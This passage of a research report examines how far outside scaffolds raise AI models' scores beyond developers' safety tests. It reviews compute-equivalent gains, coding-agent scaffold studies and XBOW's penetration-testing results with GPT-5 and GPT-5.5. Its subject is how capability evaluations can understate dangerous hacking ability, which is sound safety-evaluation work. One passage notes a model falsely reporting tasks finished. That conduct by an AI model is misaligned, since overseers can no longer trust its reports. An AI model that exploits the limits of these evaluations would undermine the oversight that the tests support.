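Other weaknesses may have made the figures too high or too low. METR had dropped some task families on which a trial agent never succeeded, which may have inflated the differences between agents. It spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, and a better effort might have shrunk OpenAI's 26 points. The reasons why the 8-point figure may be too low matter more for setting a margin. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. OpenAI had probably also done more to improve performance on ordinary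 tasks than on dangerous ones, which would leave outsiders more to gain on the dangerous ones.

Results from one model family are also a weak guide to the others. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions that made up a fifth of the weight in METR's experiment. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so better planning may not explain the whole gap. The strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.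 This is a good reason not to expect G to shrink by itself as models improve.

The meaning of "modest" outside effort has also changed. METR's scaffolds represented about a year of its own progress, but a customer in 2026 can ask a stronger model to write the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini did much better in scaffolds written by stronger models than in its own. The best scaffolds relied on regularities in the benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to a real network. Still, the skill needed to build a good scaffold is evidently becoming easier to obtain.

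### Why compute does not convert into points

Suppose a developer accepts that customers' scaffolds will be worth a fivefold increase in training compute. To turn that into points on its own test of, say, hacking ability, it still needs a curve showing how plain models' scores on that test rise with training compute.

Such curves are usually steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Lifland and colleagues fitted one to HumanEval, on which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2. A fivefold increase then raises a score of 50% to about 69%, a score of 5% to about 11%, and a score of 90% to about 95%. The same margin in compute therefore adds about 19 points to a score in the middle of the curve and 5 or 6 to a score near either end. The slope would be different on another test, and the developer would have to measure it with a series of models of different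 sizes.

Some tests have no useful curve. Where extra training hardly helps, even a small improvement produces an enormous CEG. For extra training on scientific papers combined with taking the most common answer, Davidson and colleagues got an estimate of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which they considered implausible. In other cases C′ does not exist, because a model without access to a computer, for example, cannot break into a network whatever its training. Davidson and colleagues gave this problem as their reason for leaving many scaffolds without an estimate.

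*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether models could be trained to match a scaffolded model without using a scaffold. Models of the same size fell short, while larger ones could narrow or close the gap. But the paper also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a model limited to a short stretch of reasoning cannot reproduce certain scaffolds that carry out a search, so no increase in training compute is equivalent to those scaffolds.

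Even a well-measured CEG applies only to the task and model size used to measure it. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a CEG above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but about 1 on translation. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* extrapolates efficiency gains to the largest 2025 training runs and attributes 91% of them to two innovations whose benefit depends strongly on scale. Those innovations changed training rather than scaffolding, but they suggest that a multiplier measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

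### Later numbers

Lifland and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to build on the CEG by trying to turn it into a forecast. They adjusted the published figures for an imagined average task, guessed how well techniques combine, and estimated that the total gain grows about tenfold a year. Other reasonable guesses about how techniques combine gave anything from fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, concluded that the CEG "has serious flaws", and recommended that future work mostly follow raw scores instead.

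Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) nevertheless used it again, estimating that training models to reason at length helped about as much as a 10× increase in compute, with individual estimates between 1× and 100×. This gain comes from the developer's own training, so the developer's tests already include it. It raises S, the developer's score, but doesn't indicate how much customers will add.

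Gundlach, Brown and colleagues revisited scaffolds using data from a public leaderboard. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one made for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another. They also had too little data over time to say how much room for improvement was left, which a safety margin has to cover.

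*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to putting a number on the margin for a dangerous skill. The researchers gave an imagined attacker an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and eight hours on one high-end AI chip. Without outside help, the attacker could retry, allow longer runs, rewrite the prompt after failures, train the model on its own successes or have it redesign its own scaffold. The best use of that computing time raised the success rate on hacking puzzles by more than 40% of its starting value, which would take a model from 50% to above 70%.

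Real attackers can use far more than eight hours of chip time, so this is a lower bound on what they could gain on such puzzles. But the test set had only 36 puzzles, taken from a competition for high school students. Retries also help much less against a live system that locks an account after a few failed logins, so G depends on the target even for a single model.

OpenAI avoided the need for a multiplier when it released open models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained a model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and measured the result. This replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, and seems the better method when a developer has the resources for it. But the researchers used only basic browser and terminal tools, and acknowledged that they might have underestimated what the model could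 do as a result, so the part of the margin that covers other people's scaffolds was still a guess.

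## Coding agents: large gaps in 2024, small ones in 2026

The best evidence on how much a scaffold adds to a model comes from software engineering, because many groups have run the same models in different scaffolds on the same tasks. Much of it comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in public Python projects. The agent receives the project and a description of the bug, and must edit the code so that it passes hidden tests. These results are only indirect evidence about G, the gain that customers add, because fixing bugs isn't dangerous in itself.

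In 2024 the gaps looked large. Guo and colleagues collected scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in six scaffolds, ranging from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, a difference of 100 repaired faults. But Anthropic released two versions of the model that year, in June and October, and the lowest score is for the June version. The other five scores range from 49.0% to 53.6% and are for the October version wherever the sources specify one. An unknown share of the 20-point gap therefore came from a better model. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless, which has no agent loop and has the model find the fault, repair it and check the repair in a fixed order.

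Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, reported an even larger gap. They wrote a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with it, against 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the top scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or more computation per task. They often also built in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the fault, writing a test and retrying. Customers can do all of this, so all 29 points would count towards G for a developer that had tested only with the simple scaffold.

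The gaps were smaller for 2025 models. For Anthropic's Opus models, Guo and colleagues list outside scores from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of about four points, although the lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and the others to Opus 4.5. Following one scaffold across several models shows the trend more clearly. One such scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines long and gives the model only a command line.

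| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best outside scaffold listed | Developer's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The gap between scores with the minimal scaffold and with the developer's own fell from 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.1 for Opus 4.5, and was 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. These are public scores rather than results from a controlled experiment, and other settings matter about as much as the scaffold. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent with medium instead of extended reasoning.

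In each row, the developer also did better than the outsiders. If Anthropic's safety tests got as much out of Opus 4.5 as its published run did, customers using these scaffolds got no more out of the model on this benchmark than the safety tests did.

### A forecast that missed the narrowing

Pimpale and colleagues used their two kinds of score to forecast how agents would perform a year later. The difference between their forecasts for weak and strong elicitation is in effect a forecast of G, although they did not set out to make one.

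They worked in two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, from the model's release date. Among the best models at each date, the rating z rose roughly in a straight line with the date x:

z = cx + d.

The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score y with an S-shaped curve:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

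For weak elicitation, they fitted this curve to the scores of 17 models in their own simple scaffold. For strong elicitation, they added the best scores from public leaderboards. They had tested six such methods on a set of 38 models by predicting the newer models' scores from those of the older ones. The method they chose had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points, the second-best result, and it uses ratings that are public for nearly all leading models. But the test covered question-and-answer benchmarks, so it gave no direct evidence of how well the method predicts agents' scores.

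Pimpale and colleagues forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores in January 2026 would be 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. Among models from late 2025, the best published scores that Guo and colleagues list are 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. The strong forecast was about 6 points too high, well within the method's usual error. The weak forecast was about 23 points too low, judging by the 76.8% that Opus 4.5 reached in mini-SWE-agent, a different scaffold from the one Pimpale and colleagues wrote but at least as bare. The gap between weak and strong elicitation was about 4 points, compared with the 33 they had forecast.

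They also forecast that agents would reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) and in January 2028 with weak elicitation. Liu and Han (2026) later reported in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 92% in mini-SWE-agent on the hard and easier tasks they ran, taken together. A minimal scaffold passed 90% more than a year before the weak-elicitation forecast and within the strong-elicitation interval.

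The most likely reason for the error is that Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. They warned that this might make their forecasts too cautious, and the forecast for weak elicitation was. A developer that had used their forecast gap as a safety margin would have allowed for 33 points, but the scaffolds on this benchmark added about 4.

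### Holding the model fixed

In 2026 several researchers ran controlled comparisons, changing the scaffold and leaving the model and the tasks alone.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common assumption that a model works best in its own developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. Both also ran in deepagents, a scaffold that works with any provider's models. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in each scaffold. Sixty-one tasks were repairs to three private codebases, and 19 were programming contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

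Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. Both differences are 1.25 points, in opposite directions. But with 80 tasks, the 95% interval for Opus runs from 10 points worse in its native scaffold to 7.5 points better. Arjmandi stresses that such intervals do not show that the scaffolds are equivalent.

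The average for Opus also combines two large, opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind the neutral one on repairs and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so it needs a fresh test. If the split is real, an average over many kinds of task is a poor way to estimate G, because a capability threshold usually concerns one kind.

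The time limit rule also affected the comparison. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded the code written by then. Opus hit the limit in 32 of its 160 runs in the neutral scaffold, and 11 of those had already produced a correct repair. Counting those 11 as failures would have cut the neutral scaffold's score by about 7 points and made Anthropic's scaffold look clearly better.

Liu and Han, at Shandong University, tested whether changing the scaffold affects a score more than rerunning the same agent. They ran seven models in three coding agents, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run, while switching models changed 26%.

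They also ran four of the models on 447 easier tasks, which gave them enough data to estimate how large the scaffold's effect could be. In eight of the 12 comparisons (four models, three pairs of scaffolds), the 90% interval for the difference in score lay entirely within 5 points either way. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

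A single run can be misleading. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant on its own but not when Liu and Han combined the runs. They calculate that a test with only 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time.

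In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Each scaffold had a typical way of failing that was the same with both models. Goose usually stopped when stuck, OpenHands often submitted wrong answers, and OpenCode tended to run out of time.

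METR made a similar comparison with its own tests in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR usually measures a model's horizon, the length of task the model can handle, in one of two general scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions at each step and other copies rate them. Critics suspected that the developers' polished coding products would do much better than these scaffolds. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared each with the general scaffold it had already used for that model.

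To allow for chance, METR resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was, if anything, worse. Raising the budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR's earlier tests with several other Anthropic and OpenAI models had not shown major improvements either.

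These tests may understate what the products can do, because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR also used the general GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. It doubted that the specialised version would more than double the horizon, but a doubling would be a large change for a developer with a narrow safety margin.

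The GAIA study by Starace is the main exception among the comparisons with leading models. It found a gap of 14 or 28 points for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, depending on how one counts the spoiled runs. Two scaffolds that made the model plan before acting did about equally well, and a plain loop did much worse. On the harder questions, agents in the plain loop made more than twice as many tool calls on average. Their runs with a failed tool call ended in a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% in the planning scaffolds.

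Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have added a step that Opus 4.7 would normally have done itself. A developer that tests a model with full reasoning should probably expect a smaller gap, though nobody has repeated the study with reasoning on.

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Tasks | Difference in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
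| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's minus neutral | 80 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 (95%) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's minus neutral | 80 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | 391 | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 (90%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code minus OpenCode | 391 | +1.8 | +0.2 to +3.5 (90%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose minus OpenCode | 50 | −2.0 | −12.0 to +8.0 (95%) |
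| MiniMax M2.5 | Goose minus OpenCode | 50 | −8.0 | −18.0 to 0.0 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Planning team minus plain loop, harder GAIA questions | 86 | +14.0 | +6.2 to +22.1 (95%) |

### Cost as a hidden gain

Scaffolds with similar scores can differ widely in cost, which matters for G because a customer can spend the savings on retries. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. For the same money, a customer using OpenCode could make about three attempts at a task instead of one.

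Vats and Golev report a much larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Much of this difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total with Qwen 3.6 Plus is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn, which seems too few for an agent that has to resend its instructions and earlier work to the model every turn. Goose may be leaving repeated text out of its count. The first version of Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* had a related error, in which the accounting software counted some stored text twice for the neutral scaffold. After the correction, the neutral scaffold's estimated cost per solved task with Opus 4.8 was 1.3 to 1.6 times as much, down from 2.6 times.

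### Models that still depend on their scaffold

The scaffold still matters a great deal for many weaker and open models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 software faults, with three runs of every combination. The success rate of Qwen 3.6-flash varied by 24.3 points, from 38.5% to 62.8%. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each varied by about 10 points.

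One weak design accounts for much of these gaps. A scaffold called GenericAgent came last with all three models, and another of the seven was an automatically improved version of it. Without those two, the gaps fall to 10.3 points for Qwen, 4.4 for GLM and 5.6 for DeepSeek. Qwen, the weakest model, still has the largest gap, but a customer who already avoids this design has much less to gain from switching scaffolds.

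*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered more models and a wider range of office and software work. It ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, once each, and gave partial credit for finished parts. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less across scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen).

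Partial credit makes the scaffolds look more alike than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models. Its score varied by only 6.6 points across scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 points. For GLM-5.3, that share varied by 13.5 points. An attack that is four-fifths complete may achieve nothing, so the share of tasks completed in full is probably the better guide for a dangerous task. Yao and colleagues did not repeat any runs, so some of these differences must be due to chance.

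When a scaffold does badly with a particular model, it is often because of a specific fault in how the two work together. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks. The model often wrote replies longer than the scaffold allowed. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended on a truncated reply, and 33 of them failed. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23).

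*Singularity-Bench* (2026) had AI agents build coding scaffolds, which were then run with other models. A scaffold by GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.435 with GLM 5.3 but 0.072 with MiniMax M3, mainly because it accepted MiniMax's incorrect reports that it had finished. One built with DeepSeek scored 0.366 with MiniMax and 0.094 with GLM. In two of the GLM runs, it copied a broken command back into the conversation, and the model's provider then rejected every later request. Each score comes from a few pass-or-fail tasks, so the exact figures are unstable, but the faults are real and easy to fix once someone has read the logs.

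A scaffold can also be poorly suited to the task. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 on electrical engineering problems in OpenCode and 0.44 in Aider. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small proprietary model, scored 0.71 in OpenCode and 0.51 in Aider. Aider is a tool for editing code, and these tasks required written answers.

The largest effect came from the adapter that connects the scaffold to the test. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in a scaffold called OpenClaw with two different adapters. The simple adapter required the model to write its changes as a patch, in a format where one wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable. The test software could not apply 69% of the patches, and the model scored 19.3%. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and extracted the changes itself, and the score rose to 71.2%.

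A developer using the simple adapter would have underestimated the same model by 52 points, more than any difference between scaffolds in these studies. Faults can also raise a score. Some of the test projects still contained later versions of the code, including the official repairs. When Zheng and colleagues removed these later versions, Opus 4.7's score on the affected set fell by 8 points. Reading a sample of failed and successful runs would catch most such problems, and it takes much less work than building a new scaffold.

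Many of the models with large gaps have public weights, so their developers can't withdraw them if customers find a better scaffold. These models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, which lowers S, the developer's own score. Even so, a developer that releases weights should plan for a larger G.

### Why the gaps shrank

One explanation is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them, such as planning, choosing tools and checking their own work. Liu and Han found direct support for this when they ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without its file-editing tools, then without its command line, and then in a version of the product from a year earlier. Each time, the model finished within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, among four open models, planning made the weaker ones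 more accurate but only saved money for the stronger ones. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the two larger scaffolds. This fits the idea that reasoning and scaffolding can substitute for each other, though 11 points is only five tasks.

Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. The leading models seem much less dependent on their scaffold. Opus 5.5, for example, did as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Anthropic's own product on the hard tasks.

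The gaps may also be small because scores on these benchmarks are already near the maximum. On the easier tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. That two-point difference means 29% fewer failures in Claude Code, and the same improvement in the odds of success would raise a score of 50% to about 59%. The difference was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance. But a small gap between scores near the maximum cannot show that the gap would also be small on harder tasks.

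METR's horizon measurements have the same problem. A commenter writing on METR's behalf, in reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, conceded that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was too long for METR's tasks to measure accurately. Even a much better scaffold might not show an advantage on such a test.

Scores close to the maximum can't fully explain the small gaps, because some gaps are small even in the middle of the scale. Both models scored near 50% on Arjmandi's tasks. *PLE* (2026) ran Opus 5.5 three times in each of seven scaffolds on an engineering exam of 85 tasks, and its average scores ranged from 47.3% to 50.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7%, and the difficulty of the task 32%. Gemini 4 Argon, also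 one of the newest models, was less consistent on the engineering exam, scoring between 38.4% and 43.2% in six of the scaffolds and 31.1% in the seventh.

The scaffolds may also have become more alike. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and compared eight of them with their versions from three months earlier. They found makers copying one another outright. Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for the points where users can attach their own programs, and it could import Claude Code's sessions and settings. OpenHands could read Claude Code's plug-ins. If everyone copies the best ideas, swapping one product for another will change little.

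Copying can't explain why mini-SWE-agent keeps up with the larger products, because mini-SWE-agent leaves out nearly everything they share. But in these comparisons, all of them generally make one attempt at a task with one model and general-purpose tools, and stop when the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. A customer who wants more from a model would change these things by adding retries, a verifier, specialised tools or a much larger budget. The 62.2% scaffold of 2024 differed from the simple one by including some of these additions, which the 2026 comparisons mostly left out.

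Ordinary comparisons also rarely test context limits. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens, which its record of the work soon filled. Shortening old tool results, and stepping in when the agent repeated itself or stalled, raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same changes helped three other models without further tuning. Current models have far larger windows, but an agent that works for days will fill those too.

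Training probably explains most of why the gaps narrowed on ordinary coding tasks, because they stayed small even where the models had plenty of room to improve. For a leading model with its reasoning switched on, a developer can reasonably assume that customers will gain no more than about 5 points on such tasks by swapping one well-made general scaffold for another. The evidence does not support the same assumption for a scaffold built for one dangerous job. Only six of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks concerned security, and no scaffold succeeded in more than 17% of its attempts at them.

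A small gap may also mean that nobody has tried hard to widen it. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that strong elicitation would add 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench.

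## GPT-5 in XBOW's penetration-testing agent

Comparisons of general coding scaffolds leave out scaffolds built for one dangerous job, which matter most for a capability threshold. XBOW sells one, an automated penetration tester that attacks a customer's website with permission and reports the weaknesses it finds. In August 2025, eight days after OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity, XBOW reported that the model had more than doubled its agent's performance. The experiment exposed a weakness in one way of judging a new model, but it did not measure how much OpenAI's tests had missed. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, wrote that XBOW's harness had "unlocked a beast", and many readers took the result as proof that the tests had missed most of what GPT-5 could do.

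### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests, covers two kinds of cyber test. One was a set of over 100 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or website to find hidden text. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a scaffold for running commands, and counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. GPT-5 did about as well as o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

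The other was a set of five cyber ranges. GPT-5 made 30 attempts at each and solved none of them unaided. With a rough plan of the attack, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, did better, solving one range twice without help. With a plan, it also became the first model to solve a harder range based on an online shop. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because the larger model's runs were typically shorter. If so, a scaffold that kept the larger model working for longer might have raised its score.

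OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not meet the High threshold. It also said the puzzle results were probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance".

Another result in the same document suggests that the tie with o3 depended on the test. Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, ran GPT-5 on the firm's own challenges, allowing up to 50 turns on each and trying to get the model's best performance. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. It completed 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its own summary, Irregular described the model as smarter than its predecessors but not a dependable offensive tool.

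### XBOW's scaffold and its figures

XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes a scaffold that gives each agent one part of a website and one type of flaw to look for. At each step the agent runs a terminal command, a script or one of XBOW's own tools, and reads the result. If the agent hasn't succeeded after 80 steps, the scaffold usually replaces it with a new one, because false assumptions build up over a long run.

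De Moor and Ziegler (2025) describe the other layers around this loop in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. XBOW built tools with inputs and outputs suited to language models, which struggle with the browsers and attack software that human testers use. Different agents specialise in different kinds of flaw. A coordinator ranks the leads, tracks what the agents have learned about the target and sends the agents back to try other angles. Separate validators check each exploit before XBOW reports it, so the scaffold has the kind of verifier that makes retries worthwhile.

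Before GPT-5, XBOW's agent performed best with a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The scaffold picked one of the two models at random for each step, and each model received the other's earlier messages as if they were its own. In August 2025 XBOW replaced this mixture with GPT-5 and compared the results.

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
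| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| Share of the other engine's findings found in one run | 23% | 70% |
| False alarms among file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |

XBOW had also just shown a live run of its agent at a security conference, using real targets from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. When XBOW repeated the run with GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same short time.

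Whether this is a doubling depends on the measure. The benchmark score rose by a factor of 1.4, while the failure rate fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%. The third row of the table supports a larger increase. If both of its figures compare the same two lists of findings, the flaws common to both make up 70% of the older list and 23% of GPT-5's, so GPT-5's list would be about three times as long (0.70 / 0.23 ≈ 3). But XBOW combines findings from several runs in real tests, and if these lists were made that way, the calculation does not show how many flaws GPT-5 finds in a single run.

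Retries could also have narrowed the older engine's gap to GPT-5. XBOW had found that two attempts with the Sonnet and Gemini mixture solved 68.8% of tasks. If the benchmark had not changed by August, a second attempt would have closed more than half of the 24-point gap.

### Two engines in one scaffold

XBOW kept its scaffold and changed the model, so its comparison measures the difference between models, not GPT-5's elicitation gap. Measuring that gap would require running GPT-5 on the same tasks in both OpenAI's scaffold and XBOW's.

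| Model | In OpenAI's scaffold, on OpenAI's puzzles | In XBOW's scaffold, on XBOW's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About level with GPT-5 | Disappointing, with no score given |
| Sonnet and Gemini | No score given | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 79% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports the 27%. The 52-point difference between that score and XBOW's 79% can't be taken as G, the gain from a customer's scaffold, because the two tests used different tasks. OpenAI's puzzles include cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, whereas XBOW's tasks are real flaws in open-source web applications. G would be 9 points if GPT-5 scored 70% on XBOW's tasks in OpenAI's scaffold, and 59 points if it scored 20%. Nothing XBOW published in August rules out either score.

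The comparison is better evidence that the ranking of models depends on the scaffold. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 performed as well as o3. In XBOW's agent, it was the best model the company had tried, while de Moor and Ziegler "didn't get much joy out of o3". They think early reasoning models planned too much for a job that is mostly searching. One agent using DeepSeek R1 spent many minutes reasoning before sending the website a request, then wrote an elaborate attack that got none of the site's addresses right. GPT-5 wrote long sequences of commands that explored the target and chose the next step based on what they found.

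This is a problem for any developer that judges a new model by comparing it with an older one it considers safe. Suppose two models both score 27% in the developer's scaffold, and a customer's scaffold adds 5 points to the older model and 40 to the newer one. The developer has measured S correctly for both, but because G differs, the older model's safety record is little evidence that the newer one is safe. GPT-5's tie with o3 was therefore less reassuring than it looked, though OpenAI also relied on GPT-5's failure on every range.

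The tasks also differed, which may explain some of the change in ranking. XBOW later published a cleaner example, in which the agent and tasks stayed the same and only the limit on each model's work changed. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer flaws than earlier models when all had the same number of steps. Opus 4.7 took smaller steps than Opus 4.6, which wrote long scripts that tried several things at once. When the two models had the same number of tokens instead, Opus 4.7 got further.

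That result also casts some doubt on the August figures. GPT-5 did a lot of work in each step, so the 80-step limit favoured it. Its median of 17 steps, against 24 for the older engine, does not show that it did less work, and its lead on the benchmark might have been smaller under a token limit.

In a similar reversal, OpenAI's scaffold got more out of its next big cyber model than an outside tester's did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company let the model use up to ten context windows per task, with compaction between them, and that it scored 76% on the hacking puzzles, 49 points above GPT-5. Irregular, the outside tester, did not have time to experiment much with compaction. On its challenges, the new model did about as well as GPT-5 or slightly worse, solving 9 of 17 medium challenges to GPT-5's 11. The tasks differed here too, but OpenAI attributed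 much of the improvement to the model's ability to work across several context windows.

### GPT-5.5 and the changing benchmark

In April 2026, XBOW reported another large improvement after early access to GPT-5.5. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that XBOW's agent missed 40% of known flaws with GPT-5, 18% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also did better without a website's source code than GPT-5 did with it, so changing the model helped more than giving the old one the source code.

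GPT-5's miss rate is 40% in the April report, about twice the 21% implied by the 79% pass rate reported in August 2025. XBOW does not explain the difference. The newer benchmark may be harder, since XBOW had replaced an earlier set of tasks once its agent became too good at them. The April figures show the pass rate rising from 60% to 90% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Combining the two reports to get a rise from 79% to 90% would be misleading.

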